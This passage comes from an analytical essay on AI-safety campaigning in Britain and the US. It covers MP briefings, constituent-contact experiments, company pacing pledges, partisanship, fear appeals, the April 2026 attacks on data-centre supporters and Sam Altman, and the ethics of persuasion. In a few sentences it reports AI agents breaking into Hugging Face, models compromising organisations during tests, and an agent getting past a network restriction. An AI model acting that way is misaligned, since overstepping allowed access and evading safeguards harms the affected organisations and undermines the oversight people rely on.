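Joseph Miller, its director, answered that he believed three MPs had used the notes: Ben Lake, Iqbal Mohamed and Shockat Adam. Mohamed later tabled one of the group's amendments and asked for its advice before questioning ministers. Lake didn't table the amendment but kept in touch. Miller thought two MPs, one peer and four or five staff had attended a film screening that the group held in Parliament.

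These answers suggest that PauseAI UK saved work for a few MPs who already wanted to speak, and that at least one of them came back for more help. The answers don't show that the memo changed anyone's mind, and most of the 650 recipients may never have opened it.

Next time, the group could learn more by sending the memo to a randomly chosen half of MPs, inviting all MPs to co-sign an amendment a few weeks later, and comparing how many in each half sign. It could also write two versions of the memo, each with a different memorable fact, and search the official record of the debate for both facts. That would show who had used the memo, though not whom it had persuaded.

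### Calls from constituents

Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole ran the kind of test that British campaigners lack. In *Call Your Legislator*, they randomly assigned Michigan state legislators either to be contacted by constituents about a specific bill or to a control group. Contact raised the probability that a legislator would support the bill by about 12 percentage points, according to the working-paper abstract that Washington Monthly published. Bergan (2015) explains in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* that the effect didn't depend on a legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was.

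The Michigan legislators received about 22 messages each. An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire found a larger effect, 20 points, from an average of three messages, according to *Writing Your Representatives*. If 50 members of a state legislature each received 22 messages about an AI bill and the Michigan effect held, the bill would gain about six votes from 1,100 messages. That could decide a close vote, with far fewer participants than a mass movement.

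Michigan has only 148 state legislators, so the margin of error is wide. Members of Congress also hear from many more people than state legislators do, and on a major AI bill the companies would lobby against the campaigners. Bergan says researchers know relatively little about advocacy campaigns.

British figures suggest that untargeted messages are much less effective. ControlAI's British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which lgonza estimates led directly to between five and ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, compared with about two meetings per signature. Some of the emails may have helped secure the meetings, though, and the recipients were not chosen at random. PauseAI UK hopes one day to have 20 volunteers in every constituency, close to the Michigan number. Its 100 or so reliable volunteers would be enough for five constituencies,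 if they lived there.

### Employees and executives

A company can slow down without a law, so some campaigners try to persuade its staff. More than 1,100 employees had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it came out in July 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and governments to cooperate globally.

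Private conviction explains some of this. Amodei had already warned of "real danger" in a 38-page essay in January, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, written before the July incidents, compared politicians to Treebeard, the giant tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But since he was already worried in January, conviction alone doesn't explain why he called for a slower pace in September.

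The summer's incidents are the most likely reason. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. The heads of OpenAI and xAI soon joined the call for pacing, and a shock to the whole industry explains why rivals spoke up together. Staff may have added pressure. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning only days before the essay, and protests by OpenAI employees had led an executive, Greg Brockman, to drop a political gift.

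Public pressure looks like the weakest explanation. The marches were small, and results in the best repeated poll barely changed between March and the autumn. The outcry over Coxon's resignation could have affected the timing, though. Commercial interest is harder to rule out. Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay "also reads as a positioning statement", and an executive who asks the whole industry to slow down looks responsible even if rivals refuse.

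The employees' letter is weak evidence that campaigners persuaded anyone, because some people join AI companies to work on safety and are already worried when they arrive. Researchers could ask the signers when they came to their view and what led them to it.

The companies' next steps were less dramatic than their leaders' writing. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators can report a danger, but their presence doesn't slow training. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay. OpenAI did pause training of its most capable models that month, but the Press Trust of India attributed the decision to a separate incident, in which an agent had got past a network restriction. In November Amodei published a second part of the essay,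 with principles for legislation that included measures to manage the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*.

ControlAI's founder, Miotti, doesn't regard slowing AI development as a success. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* argues that slowing down would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction and that only a worldwide ban can prevent it.

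Google may have given in to a narrower demand. In August 2025 more than 60 British politicians signed a letter from PauseAI UK accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. Google hadn't given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later it gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, as its critics had wanted, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

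### Meetings or crowds

Dozens of British MPs and peers supported a ban, but ministers turned it down with no obvious harm to themselves. Their refusals fit da Rui and Fournes's argument that conviction isn't enough without pressure from voters. Politicians can also be held back by not knowing what to do. One parliamentarian interrupted a ControlAI briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" A good briefer can answer that question with a specific task.

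People who favour the insider route worry that crowds polarise opinion and simplify the argument, since a placard has no room to explain why a superintelligence is different from a chatbot. *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat* reports that a lawmaker's party mattered less in meetings than factors such as a background in computer science. American voters, by contrast, already differ sharply by party, though marches may have played no part in that.

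In practice the routes overlap. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people and sets up local chapters, and PauseAI UK writes speeches for MPs. Letters from constituents can help a campaigner get a meeting with an MP, and a briefing can help the MP turn a vague complaint from voters into an amendment. The routes can also interfere with each other. An MP may avoid a briefing if she associates the cause with people who blockade offices. If one group asks for a slower pace and another for a ban, ministers can grant the milder request and say they have listened.

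An experiment could measure how the two combine. About 600 MPs hadn't signed ControlAI's statement by May. Campaigners could divide those who still haven't into four random groups and offer a briefing, organise messages from constituents, do both, or do neither. Suppose these shares then signed:

| | No messages | Messages from constituents |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing | 2% | 5% |
| Briefing offered | 20% | 35% |

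In this invented result, messages add 3 points on their own and 15 points with a briefing, so each route makes the other more effective. If only 12% signed after getting both, the messages would be putting MPs off. Groups of 150 would probably be large enough to detect a rise from 20% to 35%, although MPs who talk to each other would make the difference between groups less clear.

An MP risks little by signing, so the researchers should keep tracking the same four groups until there is a vote in which the government tells its own MPs to oppose an AI bill. If Labour MPs who received only a briefing still vote for the bill, then convincing MPs is enough. If the only rebels are those whose constituents also wrote to them, da Rui and Fournes are right.

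## Can raising the alarm make things worse?

Some critics think warnings about AI can do much worse than fail to persuade people. They fear that talk of superintelligence attracts people who want to build it, that one political party will reject AI safety because the other supports it, that frightened people will give up, and that a few of them will turn to violence.

### Warnings that attract builders

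Anyone who warns that AI could take over the world is also saying that it could be extraordinarily powerful. An investor or a general who hears the warning may remember only that AI could be powerful.

Something like this happened in the industry's early years. The founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference that MIRI helped run under its earlier name. In 2014 Elon Musk read *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and told his followers that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The next year Sam Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. They launched OpenAI that December. Several of its staff later left, partly over safety, and founded Anthropic. In 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up advanced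 AI and had been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman was teasing a critic when he wrote that post, so it is weak evidence. His message to Musk is better evidence, because he wrote it privately and at the time. It suggests that fear of AI influenced who built the technology and when. But neural networks began winning image-recognition contests in 2012, thanks to cheap graphics chips and large datasets, and Google was already hiring the people who knew how to train neural networks. Without the warnings, much of the same research would probably have gone ahead, perhaps a few years later.

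Founders and investors no longer need warnings to learn that AI is powerful, because they have seen ChatGPT. The more serious concern is that warnings could prompt governments to build it faster. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The letter helped start the Manhattan Project, which built one, while Germany never came close. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people.

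Whether a warning encourages or discourages a government depends on what it says about control. Let V be what a government would gain from a superintelligence it controlled, L what it would lose if the system escaped, and q the chance of keeping control. Building one looks worthwhile if

q × V > (1 − q) × L

Suppose V is 100 and L is 1,000. A government that puts q at 95% expects to gain 95 and lose 50, so it builds. If a campaigner persuades it that q is only 90%, the expected gain falls to 90 and the expected loss rises to 100, so it doesn't build. But if the campaigner also convinces it that superintelligence would be twice as valuable, the expected gain rises to 180 while the expected loss stays at 100, so it builds. A campaigner should therefore spend more time explaining why nobody would control a superintelligence than describing what one could do.

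The inequality doesn't account for rival countries. If China would build the system anyway, an American halt doesn't avoid the loss, and a president convinced of the danger may still prefer to race. In that case, warnings help only if they come with a credible plan for stopping both countries.

### When one party owns the warning

AI was slow to become a partisan subject. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) investigated why in a preregistered experiment, publishing their plan before collecting data. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement by an invented politician about the effects of automation and AI on the economy, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene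 and whether they would sign one of three petitions.

Support for intervention was 64% in the control group. The pessimistic statement raised it by 6.7 percentage points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement mostly affected people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together. The optimistic and balanced statements also lowered willingness to sign any petition by about 3 points, and people still willing to sign moved towards the balanced petition. Battiston and colleagues suggest that parties had little reason to pick this subject because they look for ones that divide voters.

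According to the paper's subtitle, politicising AI reduces its potential to mobilise people. That is too broad, because the pessimistic statement, which was most like a campaigner's, had no significant effect on willingness to sign a petition. Willingness was also a poor guide to who would sign, since almost 43% of the whole sample said they would and about 3% did. When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again two months later, the effects on policy preferences had disappeared.

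The experiment's most important limitation for a campaign against catastrophic risk is that the invented politician had no party. People often become polarised only when they learn which side holds a view. The statements were also about jobs, not catastrophic risk. The experiment was published as a discussion paper without peer review, and it took place nearly two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

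By autumn 2026 a party gap had opened. In the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll, 76% of Democrats and about half of Republicans opposed building new data centres in the United States, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz. Most people in both parties still said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% of adults disapprove of how President Trump handles AI. Trump opposes slowing development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think competing with China was highly important. That gives Republicans who worry about AI a reason to reject a pause.

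Climate change shows how concern about a risk can become partisan. In the late 1990s, nearly half of each American party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, compared with about four in ten Republicans. Most of the gap came from growing concern among Democrats, while Republicans' views changed little. Responses to YouGov's question about AI ending the human race have followed the same pattern so far, with concern rising only among liberals.

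Fossil fuel companies funded much of the early doubt about climate science, but prominent Democrats may have unintentionally added to the division. The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of news coverage and concluded that Republican voters were partly reacting against what Democratic politicians said. If so, a bill on superintelligence sponsored by Bernie Sanders could reduce conservative support for the cause even as it draws attention to the subject.

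AI has not become that partisan. Florida's Republican governor defends state AI laws, and the Republican who sponsored Utah's bill won his primary easily. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, and his successor may not share his enthusiasm. Researchers could measure the danger by showing people the same warning about AI attributed to a Democrat, a Republican or no one.

Some laws can pass with support from only one party. In 2022 Democrats passed the largest American climate law without any Republican votes, though Republicans repealed much of it three years later. The law avoided the Senate's 60-vote threshold because it dealt mainly with taxes and spending. A limit on AI training probably couldn't use the same procedure, and a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate, so partisan division could hurt a pause more than it hurt most climate measures.

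### Deadlines that pass

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If this hasn't happened by 2030, many people will remember his warning as a false prediction, although he said only that it "could" happen.

How much trust a campaigner loses depends on how confident the prediction was. Let r be the listener's trust that the campaigner knows the subject, f the chance of disaster the campaigner gave, and b the chance if the campaigner knows nothing special. After the date passes without a disaster, trust becomes

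r × (1 − f) / [r × (1 − f) + (1 − r) × (1 − b)]

Suppose r is 50% and b is 5%. A campaigner's credibility falls to about 17% if they gave an 80% chance of disaster, but only to about 49% if they gave 10%. A 10% chance is still high enough to justify drastic laws, so a campaigner who believes the chance is 10% gains little by exaggerating it.

Research on weather warnings supports this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where earlier warnings had more often been false alarms. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn found in an experiment that people trusted forecasts of freezing roads more when the forecast included a probability.

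Campaigners also can't gain a reputation for accuracy by predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to credit a correct prediction. They can gain one only from smaller predictions, such as AI agents escaping from tests. They would have received more credit for July's break-in if they had published a dated forecast of something like it.

### Fear with nothing to do

In the 1960s Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students pamphlets about tetanus. More frightening pamphlets made students more worried, but only about 3% of those who got just a pamphlet went for a vaccination. About 28% went when they were also given a suggestion to plan a time and a campus map showing the health centre, although they were in their final year and must already have known where it was.

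Kim Witte's extended parallel process model (1992) explains such results. A frightened person judges how serious the threat is and whether there is an effective action they could take. If they think there is, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to calm their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

Researchers disagree about how often fear backfires. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) reviewed 127 papers and found that frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average. The effect was about twice as large when the message told people what they could do, and the review found no circumstances in which fear made things worse. Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok (2013) analysed only the few experiments that varied both the threat and people's belief in the recommended action.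 They found that fear changed behaviour only when that belief was strong. Both results are reasons to give people something to do.

Almost all of this research is about health, where a vaccination protects the person who gets it. But a letter about superintelligence protects nobody unless thousands of other people also write, a government agrees, and China does too, so campaigners can't truthfully promise that writing one will work. They can make a smaller claim, for example that about 22 messages from constituents made Michigan legislators noticeably more likely to support a bill.

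Raising the alarm could lead people to despair, as many young people do about climate change. Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries in 2021, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. The survey can't show whether campaigners, the weather or inactive governments caused this belief, or whether those who held it did less about climate change.

Alarming news about AI seems to have moved some people to act. According to *Pull the plug*, a newspaper report republished by Formosa Deportiva, volunteer sign-ups to PauseAI doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face break-in and reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who helped disrupt a technology dinner in London, said she wanted to show others that "they don't have to feel powerless". But sign-up figures can't show how many people decided it was too late, and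 some of the 681 may have done nothing after signing up.

### The attacks of April 2026

On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councillor, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note reading "No data centers". Gibson had supported a data center in his district, and a city commission had approved the site five days earlier. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), on a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported in October that police had made no arrests.

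Four days later, prosecutors say, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, threw a firebomb at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. He allegedly carried a document that called for killing the heads of AI companies and warned of "impending extinction", according to The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman's home*. His public defender said he was in a mental health crisis and called the case a property crime at most. He has pleaded not guilty to charges that include attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that in July a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing.

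Threats against AI companies have also become more common. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) describes several police responses to threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. CSIS found no link between the two April attackers and no organisation coordinating them. The Soufan Center's *A Year of Monitoring* (2026) found that explicit and credible threats made up only a fraction of online opposition to data centres.

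Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI "panic", told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. She fears that someone who is certain that a company will soon kill everyone, and that laws will come too late, may think almost anything is justified.

It is hard to tell how often this happens. If the autumn polls are right, roughly 90 million American adults see a high risk of extinction from AI. Police have connected one man with an attack apparently motivated by that fear. The Indianapolis note mentioned only data centres. Anti-technology attacks also began long before worry about superintelligence was widespread, and Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, started his bombing campaign in 1978. Lubrano (2026) notes in *A Silent Escalation* that nobody has built a comprehensive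 database of such attacks, so researchers can't yet compare their frequency before and after the warnings spread.

GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites a study finding a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. The association could arise because people who distrust institutions are more likely both to fear technology and to excuse violence. Surveys also tend to exaggerate support for violence, since some respondents click answers without reading the questions.

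The industry may contribute to the problem too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, so a frightened reader may have learned of the danger from the people building AI.

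### What followed for the peaceful groups

Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. In December 2025 he wrote there that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would lead to a ban, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026). On Stop AI's forum he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told it would, and stopped posting. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

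In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to stay indoors after callers told police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, had threatened to murder people there. He had allegedly assaulted a colleague during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence, and then disappeared. Stop AI says it removed him that year. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US says she had earlier expelled him and Stop AI's other co-founder from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law.

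The attack made it easy for opponents to accuse AI critics of inspiring political violence, and some Silicon Valley figures did so, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reports. When Elmore arrived in Washington to lobby Congress, reporters asked her about the firebomb. The attack doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to recruitment, given the sign-ups that summer.

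Surveillance may be a longer-lasting harm. OECD's *US Law Enforcement Warns of Potential Anti-Tech Extremism Linked to AI* (2026) describes government monitoring of people who had expressed concern about AI and notes the possible threat to their rights. Krištopaitytė reported a similar effort by Anthropic in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026). Companies have good reason to look for threats against their staff, but sympathisers may stay away from a legal march if they expect someone to record their names. Lubrano argues that peaceful critics deserve engagement, and that treating them as a security threat helps the most radical.

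Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organising matters more after the attack, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Her view fits the research on fear, which suggests that people need an action they believe in. No study has tested whether joining a peaceful group makes a desperate person less likely to attack someone. A group can still reduce the risk by moderating its forums, reporting threats and not telling members that legal methods have failed.

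### Where informing ends

Campaigners on AI face a temptation that the climate scientist Stephen Schneider described in 1989. To get attention, he said, scientists have to offer "scary scenarios" and say little about their doubts, and each must balance being effective with being honest. He added that he hoped to be both, but people who quote him often leave that out.

Some people reject emotional campaigning altogether. The geographer Mike Hulme, who led a British climate research centre, complained in 2006 that the language of catastrophe went beyond the science and could leave people feeling helpless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to influence people manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage their capacity to reflect. By that standard, a short clip of a crying child might be manipulative even if every word in it is true.

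The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotion belongs in debates about risk because it helps people notice morally important features, such as who would suffer and whether they agreed to the danger. Arguably, someone who feels nothing on reading that eight billion people might die hasn't understood the claim.

Robert Noggle argues that persuaders manipulate people when they try to give them beliefs or feelings that the persuaders themselves consider mistaken. By that standard, Yudkowsky doesn't manipulate an audience by frightening it, because he thinks fear is the right response. A campaigner who tells people extinction is certain but privately puts the risk at 5% is manipulating them. The weakness of this test is that a sincere fanatic always passes it, so listeners also need to know that well-informed people disagree about the risk. They can then judge the speaker's confidence for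 themselves.

Being open about persuasion may not cost much, since the chatbot that argued with conspiracy believers still reduced belief when it announced its aim.

Campaigns that open with jobs or children are harder to judge. They pass Noggle's test if the campaigners think those harms are serious. But suppose a campaign collects signatures from people worried about their jobs, then presents the signatures to ministers as support for a pause. Even if everything it told the signers was true, it has used their names for something they didn't agree to. It could avoid this by printing the demand for a pause directly above the space for the signature.
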